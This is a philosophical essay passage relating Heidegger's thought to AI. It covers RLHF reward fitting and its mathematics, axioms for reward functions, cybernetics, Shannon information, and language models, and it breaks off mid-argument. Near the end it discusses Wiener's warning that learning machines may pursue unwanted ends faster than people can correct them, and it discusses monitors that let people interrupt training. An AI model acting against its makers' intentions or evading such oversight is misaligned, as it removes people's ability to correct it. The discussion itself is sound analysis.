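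Anders thought that the old sentence "all human beings are mortal" was no longer enough, because humanity as a whole could now be killed. After an ordinary death, other people may remember the person who died, but after extinction nobody would be left to remember anyone. He attributed people's calm about this to a gap between what they can produce and what they can imagine. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people in a morning, but nobody can picture or grieve for that many. He therefore asked people to stretch their imagination and fear to match their power, whereas Heidegger had treated fear of the explosion as a distraction. The gap is at least as wide for AI, since few people can imagine how a computer program might kill everyone.

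In a parable from the early 1960s, Anders has Noah put on mourning clothes and walk through the city before the flood. People ask him who has died. He answers that they have, tomorrow, and that he is mourning them now because nobody will be left to do it afterwards. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help him build the ark, so that Noah's prediction will turn out to be false.

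## Reward functions and human preferences as calculation

Heidegger feared that people might come to accept calculative thinking as the only kind, and he ranked this danger above nuclear war. Engineers who train an AI system on human preferences calculate, because they turn people's judgements into numbers and then try to maximize them. Heidegger described calculative thinking in two ways, and whether the engineers' calculation is the kind that worried him depends on which description a critic uses.

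### Two descriptions of calculation

Heidegger describes calculative thinking more broadly in the "Memorial Address", which appears in English in *Discourse on Thinking*. In his account, people think calculatively whenever they plan, do research or organise, because they take conditions as given and reckon on making them serve a purpose. They can do this without numbers or a computer. They go from one prospect to the next, each more economical or more promising than the last, and never stop to consider what it all means. Heidegger calls that kind of reflection meditative thinking. He says it takes practice and the patience of a farmer waiting for seed to come up, but anyone can begin with whatever is close at hand.

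On this description, a family planning a camping trip is calculating. Heidegger doesn't hold that against them, since he calls such thinking indispensable.

His *Postscript to "What Is Metaphysics?"*, written in 1943, describes calculation more narrowly and harshly, as something that "refuses to let anything appear except what is countable". People who calculate this way treat everything in advance as something to count, and use up what they have counted in order to go on counting. The family does not do this, because they can plan a trip without assuming that their enjoyment is a quantity.

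Engineers, like the first bridge inspector, can calculate without believing that nothing else counts, so the serious charge against them is the narrower one. We can use the mathematics of reward to check how far that charge is right.

### How comparisons become a number

AI companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters find it hard to mark an answer out of ten consistently, so developers show them two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a program that assigns a number $r$ to each answer, so that the numbers account for the raters' choices as well as possible. The usual formula is

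$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)}$$

If 100 raters compare answers A and B and 60 prefer A, the odds in favour of A are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The fitted reward gap $r_A - r_B$ is therefore $\ln(1.5)$, about 0.405. Only the gap affects the fit, so rewards of 0.405 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as 7.405 and 7.

Next, the developers adjust the chatbot. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that it gave answer $y$ before this training, and $p(y)$ the probability afterwards. The developers want a high average reward without moving too far from the original chatbot, so they look for the $p$ that maximises

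$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b \sum_y p(y) \ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum grows as the new chatbot departs from the old one, and $b$ is the price of departing. The best choice is

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/b)$$

In the example, training multiplies the original odds of A over B by $1.5^{1/b}$. The table shows the results for a chatbot that originally gave A and B equally often, and for one that gave A a tenth of the time.

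| $b$ | Share of A, from an even start | Share of A, from a start of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |

If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with $b = 1$ makes it reproduce the split among the raters. With $b = 0.1$, it gives the majority's answer almost every time, although 40 of the 100 people preferred the other one. Real training only approximates the formula, and a reward model is unreliable about answers unlike those the raters saw, but lowering $b$ still shifts the chatbot toward the majority's answer.

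### Who or what is the standing reserve?

In "The Question Concerning Technology", Heidegger describes how modern technology unlocks energy, transforms it, stores it, distributes it and switches it about again. Raters' judgements go through something similar. A rater reads two answers, draws on what she knows about the subject and clicks on one. Fitting the reward model turns her click into a small change in the rewards. The model stores this change, and the developers apply it to a vast number of answers she never saw. The reward $r(y)$ depends on the answer but not on who judged it, so one rater can replace another. The rater's position is much like that of Heidegger's forester, but she also decides which answer wins, so she is not *mere* standing reserve.

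Text is a simpler case. Developers build the original chatbot from enormous collections of writing, in which a love letter and a parking notice both serve as raw material. But the person who received the letter can still read it as before, whereas a dam changes the river for everybody.

The model itself best fits Heidegger's idea of stock. Like his airliner, it exists to be ready for use on demand, and if one copy fails another takes over. But its developers built it for that purpose, so it is hard to see what else about it they miss when they treat it as stock.

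Users have the most to lose. They supply ratings too, and the answers they receive influence what they think. Heidegger worried that magazines would make a set of opinions available on demand. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that people construct their preferences partly through interacting with AI systems. A man who asks a chatbot every evening what to cook may, after a year, like whatever it suggests, and his high ratings would suggest that it had served him well. If developers define alignment as satisfying the preferences people express, they can't distinguish a system that respects him from one that has changed what he wants. The charge of treating people as stock is strongest here, because nobody asked him whether he wanted his tastes changed.

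### Does the training level everyone down?

Shakeri argues that machine learning methods resemble what Heidegger called levelling, the reduction of every possibility to the average. The average belongs to *das Man*, "the They", the anonymous public whose views people repeat. He presents this as an interpretation and doesn't claim that any formula literally is *das Man*.

Shakeri's simplest example is squared error. Developers often train a model to predict a quantity by penalising the square of each mistake, which makes the average the best prediction. Suppose half of a café's customers come at eight and the other half at noon. A model that predicts ten o'clock is always two hours out, so its average squared error is 4. One that predicts eight is right half the time and four hours out otherwise, so its average is 8. Training therefore favours ten o'clock, when the café is empty. Shakeri concedes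 that squared error is working as intended and that statisticians have models that predict both peaks. But he is right that anyone who uses the simple method has decided to treat the difference between the two groups as error.

He also discusses the *softmax*, a function that turns a list of scores into shares adding up to one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

The formula for raters' choices is a softmax of two rewards. Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, also use a softmax to set how much they draw on each of the other words when processing a word. Shakeri observes that a word's score counts only relative to other scores, that a larger share for one word leaves less for the rest, and that every word gets some share. In his view, this excludes any significance that cannot be compared.

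This seems to read too much into how attention is divided. Someone who spends longer on one line of a letter has less time for the others, but she has not judged them to be worth less. Shakeri also cites a finding that networks made of attention alone make their representations of different words increasingly similar, but working transformers have other components that counteract this.

He is interested in the temperature $T$ because developers use it to control how varied a model's output is. At a high temperature, all answers become equally likely, which he calls complete levelling. At a low temperature, the top-scoring answer is always chosen, which he compares to Heidegger's idle talk, confident assertion without understanding. The penalty weight $b$ in RLHF works in nearly the same way, except that raising it brings back the original chatbot's habits instead of making all answers equally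 likely.

Shakeri thinks RLHF perfects the levelling. He says it trains a chatbot on the pooled preferences of anonymous workers and penalises whatever is idiosyncratic or abrasive, so the chatbot always speaks in the polite, average voice of the public.

No averaging of this kind happens in the example of A and B. Even at $b = 1$ the chatbot gives A or B, never a blend, and at $b = 0.1$ it gives A 98 per cent of the time. Strong optimisation amplifies the majority preference, so if A were a rude joke and B a polite one, the chatbot would nearly always tell the rude joke. Shakeri grants that the softmax exaggerates differences between scores, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLHF produces an average.

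His description fits better when there is a third answer. Suppose 45 raters like A best, 45 like B best, and 10 like C, a bland compromise that is everyone else's second choice. The ten who like C best split evenly between A and B as their second choice. C beats A by 55 to 45, because the raters who like B best also prefer C to A, and it beats B by the same margin. From an even start at $b = 0.1$, the chatbot gives C about 79 per cent of the time, although only a tenth of the raters liked it best. This does look like levelling, but it comes from amplifying a small lead that C happens to have, so developers can reduce the effect by optimising less strongly.

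Fitting the reward model also discards information before optimisation starts. If 60 out of 100 choices favour A over B, they may come from 60 people who would always choose A and 40 who would always choose B, or equally from 100 people with a slight, wavering preference for A. The fitted gap is 0.405 in both cases, so the reward model can't distinguish a divided public from a mildly united one. This fits very well with Shakeri's more careful statement of his view, that everything has to appear as a comparable weight on one scale.

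### What a reward function requires of values

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the grammatical form of a sentence and the preferences behind them to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, and two reward functions that produce the same ordering mean the same thing, just as a sentence and its passive version can. If the engineers doubled every reward and also doubled $b$, the chatbot would behave exactly as before. A critic who thinks something goes wrong when a value becomes a number therefore has to find the fault in the ordering rather than in the number itself.

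*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines a claim by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. It treats goals as preferences between possible sequences of events, and between gambles over those sequences. It proves that a reward for each event, with a discount factor that may depend on the event, can reproduce someone's preferences if and only if those preferences obey five axioms.

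| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Honouring both justice and mercy, if nobody can rank them |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged | Being quick while keeping average emissions under a limit |
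| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Refusing any risk to life, however small, to save time |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor set by that event | Never playing the same record twice running |

The first four conditions come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the fifth is new. Engineers can often work around a violation of the fifth, for example by letting the reward depend on the previous record as well as the current one.

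The breach of independence is less obvious. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest service it can give while keeping average emissions at or below 10 units a trip. Option A scores 30 for speed and emits 8 units. Option B scores 60 but emits 16, which breaks the limit, so the firm prefers A. If the firm then uses a slow electric car, with a speed of 10 and emissions of 2, for half of its trips, the fleet averages 20 for speed and 5 for emissions with A, and 35 and 9 with B. Both are now within the limit, so the firm prefers B, and no single reward for each trip can express what it wants.

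This bears on Shakeri's complaint that a fairness constraint makes justice commensurable with accuracy. A developer who sets a fixed limit on disparity between groups refuses to trade fairness for accuracy beyond that limit, whatever the gain in accuracy. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can break both independence and continuity. Someone still has to decide how much disparity to allow, and that decision may be unjust, but it does not set a rate for trading fairness against accuracy.

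Completeness matters most for the Heideggerian charge. It requires a person either to prefer one of two options or to be indifferent between them. A violinist who must either move home to look after her mother or stay with her orchestra may be unable to rank the two lives. If she were indifferent, an extra £50 towards the cost of moving would make her prefer to move. But although she would rather move with the £50 than without it, she still cannot rank either of those against staying.

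No reward function fits her preferences. If it gives staying a higher or lower number than going home, it attributes to her a preference she doesn't have. If it gives them equal numbers, then going home with £50 gets a higher number than staying, which also attributes to her a preference she doesn't have.

Her eventual choice may not reveal a preference, since she could have chosen the other way without having changed her mind about anything. She may have a ranking without knowing it, which is hard to rule out, but then thinking longer ought to help more than it usually does.

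The same difficulty shows up in training. Suppose a chatbot has two answers for people in her position, one advising them to go home and the other to stay. The raters can't rank the two lives either, so they split 50 to 50, and the reward model gives both answers the same reward. If someone then adds a warmer opening sentence to the first answer, and raters prefer it 55 to 45, a chatbot that started out giving each answer equally often will, at $b = 0.1$, advise about 88 per cent of these people to go home. Heidegger's phrase about letting only the countable appear is accurate here, because the form gave the raters no way to record that they couldn't rank the two lives.

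*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that engineers can usually convert other statements of a goal into preferences, but in more than one way, because those statements are incomplete. An engineer who picks one conversion therefore settles something that the person left open.

Some reinforcement learning researchers have themselves recognized the limits of reward functions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), two of them at Google DeepMind, point out that a reward function cannot express goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. The completeness axiom rules out incomparable values, which nobody can rank, and the axioms together rule out incommensurable values, which have no common unit. Abel and colleagues want researchers to know what they give up when they use a reward function, and to consider other ways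 to specify goals, such as constraints and logical conditions. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that people who work inside enframing cannot question it.

### Uncertain rewards and different rewards

One of the engineers' replies comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who accepts that people will often give machines the wrong objective. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes his warning about objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". He proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from how people behave.

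Suppose a household robot could tidy its owner's desk. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that she would value this at 10, and a 20 per cent chance that she would value it at −20 because the papers are in a careful order. If it tidies at once, the expected value is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. If it asks first, and she allows the tidying only if she wants it, the expected value is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. A robot that was certain of her preferences would have no such reason to ask. The calculation assumes that she knows what she wants and that asking has no drawbacks, but it shows how a calculating machine can have a reason to defer to people.

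Russell's proposal does not help with incomparable values, because the machine is uncertain which complete ranking the person has but assumes that she has one. A robot adviser would give the violinist a 50 per cent chance of preferring each life, find the expected values equal, and base its recommendation on the £50. As Shakeri says, a probabilistic model can represent uncertainty between interpretations but cannot recognise that a choice is incommensurable. In practice, though, the machine may ask her, and she can then think about the choice in any way she likes.

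A second reply is pluralistic alignment, aligning AI with many people who disagree. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most technical discussion is about one person and one machine, and they ask who has the right to choose the values when people hold competing ones. Developers could set $b$ so that the chatbot reproduces the split among raters, as it did at $b = 1$. But then each of the 40 people who prefer B would still get A most of the time. Fitting a separate reward for each group or person would be better, because it restores the information about who judged what.

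That answers Shakeri's complaint about pooled judgements, but not the violinist's difficulty. She doesn't disagree with anybody, and a reward function of her own would still attribute to her a complete ranking that she doesn't have. Gabriel and Ghazavi go further than most engineers in saying that technologists should consider early on whether to develop certain technologies at all, and should consult the people affected. They also think that even if Heidegger is right that the growth of technology is hard to foresee or understand, this excuses no one, because some foresight is still possible.

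### Standards and judgement instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumption, shared by the other two replies, that preferences are the basic thing to align with. It opposes the view that an aligned system should maximise the satisfaction of one person's preferences, or of many people's combined preferences. It proposes aligning a system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A good nurse, for example, has duties about honesty, consent and pain, rather than a duty to maximise her patients' preferences. A patient can hold her to those duties without either of them ranking every possible state of the world.

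This also helps with a problem that *Constructive Alignment* describes, that people's preferences come in layers. A student may want to learn French and also want somebody to write tonight's French essay for him. If he compares two answers tonight, his rating records his wish to have the essay written. A tutor's standards protect his wish to learn, even when he would rather have the essay done for him.

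Other researchers want to build systems with judgement. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve. Some of these problems involve values that can't be put on one scale, and others involve choices that will change the chooser's preferences. In one example, a mother whose children are quarrelling over money draws on her life experience to explain why their relationship should come first. Johnson and colleagues recommend strategies such as recognising one's ignorance and seeking other people's views, but they also propose to benchmark wisdom and train for it. Benchmarks aren't necessarily self-defeating, since an examiner can mark a trainee judge without reducing justice to marks. The risk is that strong optimisation would produce answers that merely sound wise to the marker.

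OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long published documents that describe how the companies' models should behave and ask them to use judgement. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and keeps only a few absolute prohibitions. Documents like these don't require a complete ranking of values, but training models to follow them brings back a single scale. Anthropic has said that Claude uses the constitution to produce training material that includes rankings of possible responses, and OpenAI has trained models by having another model score their answers against its written safety policies.

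A defender of this training can say that it ranks answers rather than lives. Raters who cannot say whether the violinist should go home may agree that the best answer explains what each choice would involve, says that no general rule settles it, and leaves the decision to her. If they give that answer the highest reward, the chatbot will learn, by maximising a number, not to rank her mother against her orchestra. I think this is the engineers' best reply, and it answers the Heideggerian charge in the narrow sense, as long as raters don't mark such answers down as evasive. The engineers are still calculating in the wide sense, but so is the family planning its trip.

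The defence is weaker for systems that act. If an AI agent manages the violinist's affairs while she is on tour, and the lease on her flat comes up for renewal, the agent must either renew it or, by doing nothing, let it lapse. Its developers can train it to ask her first, which is Russell's solution, but if she doesn't reply before the deadline, the agent will act on some ranking of the two lives, even if she has no such ranking herself.

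## Cybernetics, information and the language of machines

Developers who train a chatbot on people's ratings use each round of ratings to correct the next round of answers. Engineers call this feedback, and cybernetics is the general science of feedback. Heidegger read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and in the 1960s he came to think that it was replacing philosophy. He also thought that it was changing language, which makes this part of his work the most directly relevant to chatbots.

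### What cybernetics claimed

A household thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when its thermometer reads 18 and off when it reads 20. It needs no information about the weather or an open window, because it responds only to the difference between the set temperature and the measured one. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the response reduces the difference. The thermostat works badly when the measurement comes late. If the heating warms the room by 0.2 degrees a minute and the reading is ten minutes old, the room will be at 22 degrees before the heating goes off.

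Wiener was an American mathematician who studied the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns. He took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for a steersman, who corrects the rudder as the boat drifts. Sanguineti (2026) explains in *Heidegger ante la era de la cibernética (inteligencia artificial)* that Wiener thought the same principle governed machines, animals and people. Their performance depends on messages about their own results as well as on their supply of energy. Wiener saw a basic analogy between the nervous system and an automatic machine, since both base decisions on earlier ones. He also treated learning as feedback. A thermostat that began switching off early because the room had always become too hot would have learned something in his sense.

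### How philosophy ends

"The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking" (1964) contains Heidegger's main claim about cybernetics, that the sciences would soon take their direction from "the new fundamental science which is called cybernetics" (Joan Stambaugh's translation, printed beside the German in Ereignis' *GA14*). He thought cybernetics suited an age that regards human beings mainly as active members of society, because it is the theory of how to plan and steer their work. When the *Spiegel* interviewer asked him in 1966 what had taken the place of philosophy, he answered "cybernetics".

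Heidegger explained the step from philosophy to cybernetics most fully in an October 1965 talk, published in English as *On the Question Concerning the Determination of the Matter for Thinking* (Heidegger 2010). Philosophy, he says, breaks up into independent sciences such as psychology, sociology and political science. Cybernetics then reunites them by requiring each to present its subject as a process of steering and information. Biologists, for instance, now describe genes as instructions, and economists describe prices as signals. In his view, scientists who work this way judge a concept by what they can achieve with it and no longer ask what kind of thing they are studying.

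Heidegger defines the end of philosophy as the place where its last possibility is fulfilled, pointing to the phrase "from one end to another", in which an end is a place. Philosophers had tried to work out what nature, history, law and art are, and the sciences that grew out of philosophy have taken over that task. Heidegger therefore calls the change "the legitimate completion of philosophy" and warns against seeing it as mere decay. He also thinks a question remains, because philosophers never asked how things come to be present to people at all. That question might begin a different kind of thinking.

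This prediction was partly right. Few scientists call themselves cyberneticists today, though some governments took up the idea for a time, most ambitiously in Chile's Cybersyn project of the early 1970s. The concepts of feedback and information spread much further than the name. Sanguineti treats what Heidegger called cybernetics as equivalent to artificial intelligence, and finds him remarkably far-sighted. But the two fields have an awkward history. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, later said he had wanted to escape the association with cybernetics, and for decades many of his colleagues built programs out of logical rules. Systems that learn from their errors are closer to what Wiener had in mind.

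The claim about scientific truth is weaker, because a palaeontologist who dates a fossil isn't steering anything and would want the right date even if nobody could use it. Heidegger also expected the need to ask about modern technology to die out as technology spread. Public debate about AI seems to count against this, although he could reply that most of it concerns jobs and accidents, which are ontic matters.

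Heidegger adds that cybernetics treats the human being, for now, as "a disturbing factor" in its calculations. People's free actions upset plans, so planners will eventually try to include that freedom in the plan. He doesn't blame Wiener for this, because he thinks enframing steers cybernetics itself.

### Language as information

Heidegger gave his 1962 lecture on traditional and technological language to teachers. Meier (2013), in *Technische Sprache bei Martin Heidegger*, observes that the lecture approaches technology through information. Heidegger's standard example in his essay on technology had been a power station that stores energy, but by the 1960s it was a machine that handles messages.

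A father who tells his daughter that the grey bird by the pond is a heron gives her a fact. He also enables her to see herons where she had seen only birds. Heidegger thinks language fundamentally does the second. He calls this *saying*, by which he means showing something or letting it appear, and he regards communication as only one of its effects.

For Heidegger, technical language keeps only the effect of language. Torres Gregory describes Heidegger's example of Morse code, in which people agree on the signs in advance and each sign has one meaning. Computers need the same certainty because they run on signals that mean yes or no. Heidegger infers that the machine's technical possibilities now prescribe how language can be language, and he calls this the "severest and most menacing attack" on what is peculiar to language. He quotes Wiener's view that people can, to a certain degree, share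 language with the machines they build, but he thinks nobody could believe this without first reducing language to the transmission of signals.

Five years earlier he had discussed the "language machine" in a talk on Johann Peter Hebel, a writer of almanac stories, published as *Hebel, Friend of the House*. He meant calculating and translating machines, not tape recorders. A recorder repeats speech without interfering in it, whereas a language machine regulates in advance how people can use language. People think they are its masters, he says, but perhaps it "takes language into its management and masters the essence of the human being".

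Capra (2026), in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, gives two current examples. One is translation software good enough to make learning a foreign language seem pointless, so that people lose the critical practice that comes with learning one. This fits Heidegger's remark well, because the range of things people do with language would shrink without anyone forbidding anything. The other is *Hypnocracy*, a book on political manipulation that an Italian publisher released in January 2025 under the name of Jianwei Xun, a Chinese philosopher. It became a bestseller. Xun did not exist, and the head of the publishing house, Andrea Colamedici, had produced the text with collaborators and AI. Capra thinks this takes power away from the author. But Colamedici planned the hoax to prove the book's thesis about unreliable narratives, so he seems to have used AI as a tool for his own purpose.

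### Shannon's measure and what it omits

When Heidegger objected to treating language as information, the word already had a precise meaning. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an American engineer and mathematician, published a measure of the information a source of messages produces, in bits per message:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of message $i$. If four messages are equally likely, every $p_i$ is ¼ and $\log_2 ¼ = -2$, so $H = 4 \times ¼ \times 2 = 2$ bits, the number of yes-or-no signals needed to pick out one message. If the probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, $H$ falls to 1.75 bits, which a code can match on average by giving more common messages shorter signals.

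A message chosen from four equally likely options carries 2 bits, whether it is a clinic's diagnosis or a canteen's lunch announcement. The measure does not depend on what a message means, whether it is true, or to whom it matters. Random text also scores higher than prose. Random typing on 26 letters and a space bar produces about 4.75 bits a character, whereas Shannon later estimated that printed English carries roughly one, because a reader can guess much of what comes next.

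Shannon said in 1948 that the meaning of messages was irrelevant to the engineering problem. He wanted to find out how many messages a telephone line could carry, and his measure of information is excellent for that purpose. Heidegger's complaint applies only to people who treat the measure as an account of language.

Developers of language models might seem to be such people, because they train the models on a quantity from Shannon's theory. They give the model a text and ask it, at each point, for the probability of every possible next word (strictly, of fragments of words). If it gave the word that actually came next a probability $q$, its penalty is $-\log_2 q$. A word it had rated at ½ costs 1 bit, and one it had rated at 1/1024 costs 10. Training lowers the average penalty over $N$ words:

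$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 q(w_i)$$

If a model assumes that the four messages in the second example are equally likely, its average penalty is 2 bits, 0.25 more than $H$. Training can remove this excess but can't lower the penalty below 1.75 bits, because the rest comes from uncertainty in the source itself. Perplexity, which OpenAI proposed to use as the basis for its capability limits, is $2^L$, so training would reduce it here from 4 to about 3.4.

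The formula does not refer to meaning or truth. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, conclude that training rewards text that sounds right. This is a fair description of the training objective, but a model may need to keep track of meaning to meet it. For example, if a text describes a baker who made four cakes with three eggs each, a model that reliably predicts "twelve" for the total number of eggs has to do something equivalent to multiplying four by three.

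### Have the models formalised natural language?

Heidegger also argued in 1962 that some language always remains unformalised, because people who construct a technical language have to return to ordinary language to explain what its signs are about. This is plainly true of Morse code, which somebody has to teach in English or German. Language models learn from ordinary, unformalised text, and their success can be taken as evidence for or against his argument.

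The case against Heidegger starts from his expectation that machines would impose fixed signs with single meanings, but chatbots can usually handle puns, hints and half-finished sentences. No programmer defined the words or wrote down the grammar. The trained model is a mathematical function, and so a formal object, yet it can do much of what speakers do with their language. It can even teach a beginner Morse code in German, so the return to ordinary language can take place inside the machine. A critic who holds that some part of natural language always escapes formalisation has to identify something it lets speakers do that the model can't.

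Shakeri concedes much of this. He accepts that learning from data escapes Hubert Dreyfus's objection to programs built from explicit rules, and that the engineering has succeeded. But he argues that enframing has moved "from logic to geometry". A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space where related words lie near each other. In the model, words can be related only by being close in that space. To someone who follows baseball, by contrast, a sentence about a closer (a pitcher who finishes games) and a double play opens a world with roles and something at stake. Shakeri concludes that in the model, language is standing reserve, something to calculate with.

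The same facts can also support Heidegger. On this view, the models succeed because hundreds of millions of people first talked and wrote about things they were living through. Ackermann and Emanuilov say the models "exploit the sediment of human worldhood encoded in language". In Heidegger's account, a hammer makes sense through its connections with nails, houses and people who need shelter, and human talk follows those connections. A model recovers the pattern from the text alone. Its words refer only to other words, and it has no past or future and nothing that matters to it. Technical language, on this view, depends on natural language more heavily than ever.

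Ackermann and Emanuilov use the idea to explain *hallucination*, the production of fluent falsehoods. A model asked how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy may describe the influence, although Galileo was born nearly 1,900 years after Aristotle died. The same model often gives the right dates when asked for them directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov infer that chronology is available to the model as a fact but doesn't rule anything out in advance, whereas for people it does.

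The explanation has trouble accounting for improvement in models. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that the best current models are less likely to make this mistake, but attribute this to filters that hide an unchanged defect. If the theory treats both mistakes and corrections as consistent with the defect, the results don't test it. They also say that a model has no option to decline, because it must always produce another word. But a model can decline by producing words such as "Galileo lived much later", and developers can reward that. Another of their examples is faulty. They think people see at once which object was too close in "The candle melted the plastic cup because it was too close", but if the candle was too close to the cup, the cup was also too close to the candle, so both readings fit.

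A more philosophical version of the claim does not depend on the models' mistakes. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports Pinell's argument, which draws on Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer, that language models have not acquired natural language because they lack grounding in the world, understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. If these are part of what "language" means, no amount of fluency could be enough. That is a defensible use of the word, but then we can't use the claim to predict what the models will fail to do, so it can't support Ackermann and Emanuilov's explanation of errors.

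Language models' dependence on human language is real, but it may concern only where the models came from. Children also learn to speak from other people, and that does not make their speech second-hand. To show that the dependence continues, a critic would want evidence that models get worse when they learn mainly from text that other models wrote. Developers already train models partly on such text. Anthropic, for example, has Claude write training material from its own constitution. But Anthropic's staff wrote that constitution in ordinary prose, since they had no formal notation for good judgement. Heidegger's claim is strongest here, because someone still has to say in ordinary language what a model is for, even if the model could help draft the answer.

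Both readings also assume that models train on natural language, which is open to doubt. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) places language models in the history of writing and argues that the alphabet, tables and archives changed what people could remember and prove, rather than merely recording existing thoughts. A web page is very different from a farmer talking to his son. Heidegger went further and claimed that people around the globe already speak the language of enframing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heidegger on Language* notes. If he is right, models learn from text that enframing has already shaped, and their success with it proves little about any other kind.

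The same article reports a dispute over what Heidegger means by "language". Some scholars think he means ordinary languages such as German. Others, including Mark Wrathall, think that in his later work he means something prior to vocabulary and grammar, the way things already matter and relate to one another for people. On the first interpretation, language models are strong evidence that he underestimated what formal systems can do. On the second, even a machine that mastered every sentence of German would not count against his view, but no chatbot's success or failure could prove him right either.

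### Is the vocabulary of AI safety a metaphysics?

People who work on AI safety talk constantly of control, feedback and monitoring. All of this is Wiener's vocabulary.

Following the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Pellecchia also traces a line from cybernetics to AI through the practice of building models, which keep the relations between a thing's parts and ignore what the parts are. Scientists need such simplifications, as Wiener said. But some cyberneticists came to treat the model as the reality, among them the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who held that organisms are literally machines. Pellecchia accepts that others disagreed with McCulloch, but still thinks AI inherited the assumption.

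People can use an idea with such a history without sharing the views of its first users. A woman with diabetes may wear a pump that reads her blood sugar every few minutes and adjusts her insulin. She relies on monitoring and feedback all day, but this gives her no reason to conclude that she is a machine. To show that safety researchers share McCulloch's belief, Pellecchia would need to find it in what they write or do.

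Heidegger's account suggests asking who sets a system's limits. A theory of feedback explains how to hold a room at 20 degrees but doesn't settle whether 20 is the right temperature or who should choose it. Engineers who speak only of keeping a system within limits can easily forget that somebody set them. Heidegger also feared that cybernetics would treat people as a disturbing factor. In OpenAI's training guidelines, the monitor alerts a person who can stop the run, so the loop exists partly to let people interrupt it, which is the reverse of what he feared. The arrangement would come close to his fear if managers counted every interruption as a fault and judged the people on call by how seldom they caused one.

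Wiener is the clearest evidence that people can use the vocabulary of cybernetics without accepting the metaphysics. Sanguineti describes Wiener's warning that a machine that learns is in no way bound to make decisions people would accept, even if they have taught it good principles. Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He also thought people might discover the harm too late, because machines would act far faster than people could learn. He said the same of nuclear war, since nobody had any experience of it to learn from. This problem of the slow thermometer is very close to the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares.

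Heidegger quoted Wiener on language and learning but, as Sanguineti remarks, did not mention Wiener's fears about the abuse of this power. A Heideggerian can reply that these fears were still technological. Wiener wanted a society with values other than buying and selling, but he thought this would take a great deal of planning, and he called the new machines slaves. Even so, he wrote that people who expected these slaves to let them rest from thinking had little to hope for.

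## Whether a machine that cares about nothing can be misaligned

Wiener's warning assumes that a machine can pursue something its makers did not want. Some of Heidegger's readers reply that the alignment problem rests on a confusion, because nothing matters to a machine and so it has no goals of its own that could conflict with anyone's. Their argument depends on Heidegger's concept of care.

### Care and giving a damn

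In *Being and Time*, care (*Sorge*) is the structure of a being for whom its own existence is at stake. Thomson summarises it as "thrown projection". A student midwife did not choose her century, her mother tongue or the village where she grew up, and in Heidegger's terms she is thrown into them. She also acts for the sake of the midwife she hopes to become, which he calls projection. Things around her matter because she has both a past she did not choose and a future she is working towards, so she is upset when she fails an exam and relieved when the ward is quiet at night.

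*Sorge*, Heidegger's term for care, is the everyday German word for worry, but he does not mean a mood. A student who shrugs off an exam still has care in his sense, because shrugging it off is one way of dealing with a life she has to lead. As Thomson says, "chairs don't care". Nothing matters to a chair, even if its owner cares about it.

The American philosopher John Haugeland paraphrased care as giving a damn, and he complained that artificial intelligence fails to do this because computers don't give a damn about anything. He made this complaint in the late 1970s, when most AI programs followed rules written by hand, but it does not depend on how a program works. Thomson applies it to today's chatbots, which he says confront their users with "an artificial mind that doesn't really mind at all".

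Shakeri offers a reason why models lack care, which is that they cannot die. On his account, people's awareness of death makes their choices urgent, and care arises from this urgency. "Unless a model can rot, it cannot care", he writes. One of his examples comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below one. Shakeri says that developers discount later rewards to keep the sum finite and not to model mortality, so the agent in effect has infinite lives.

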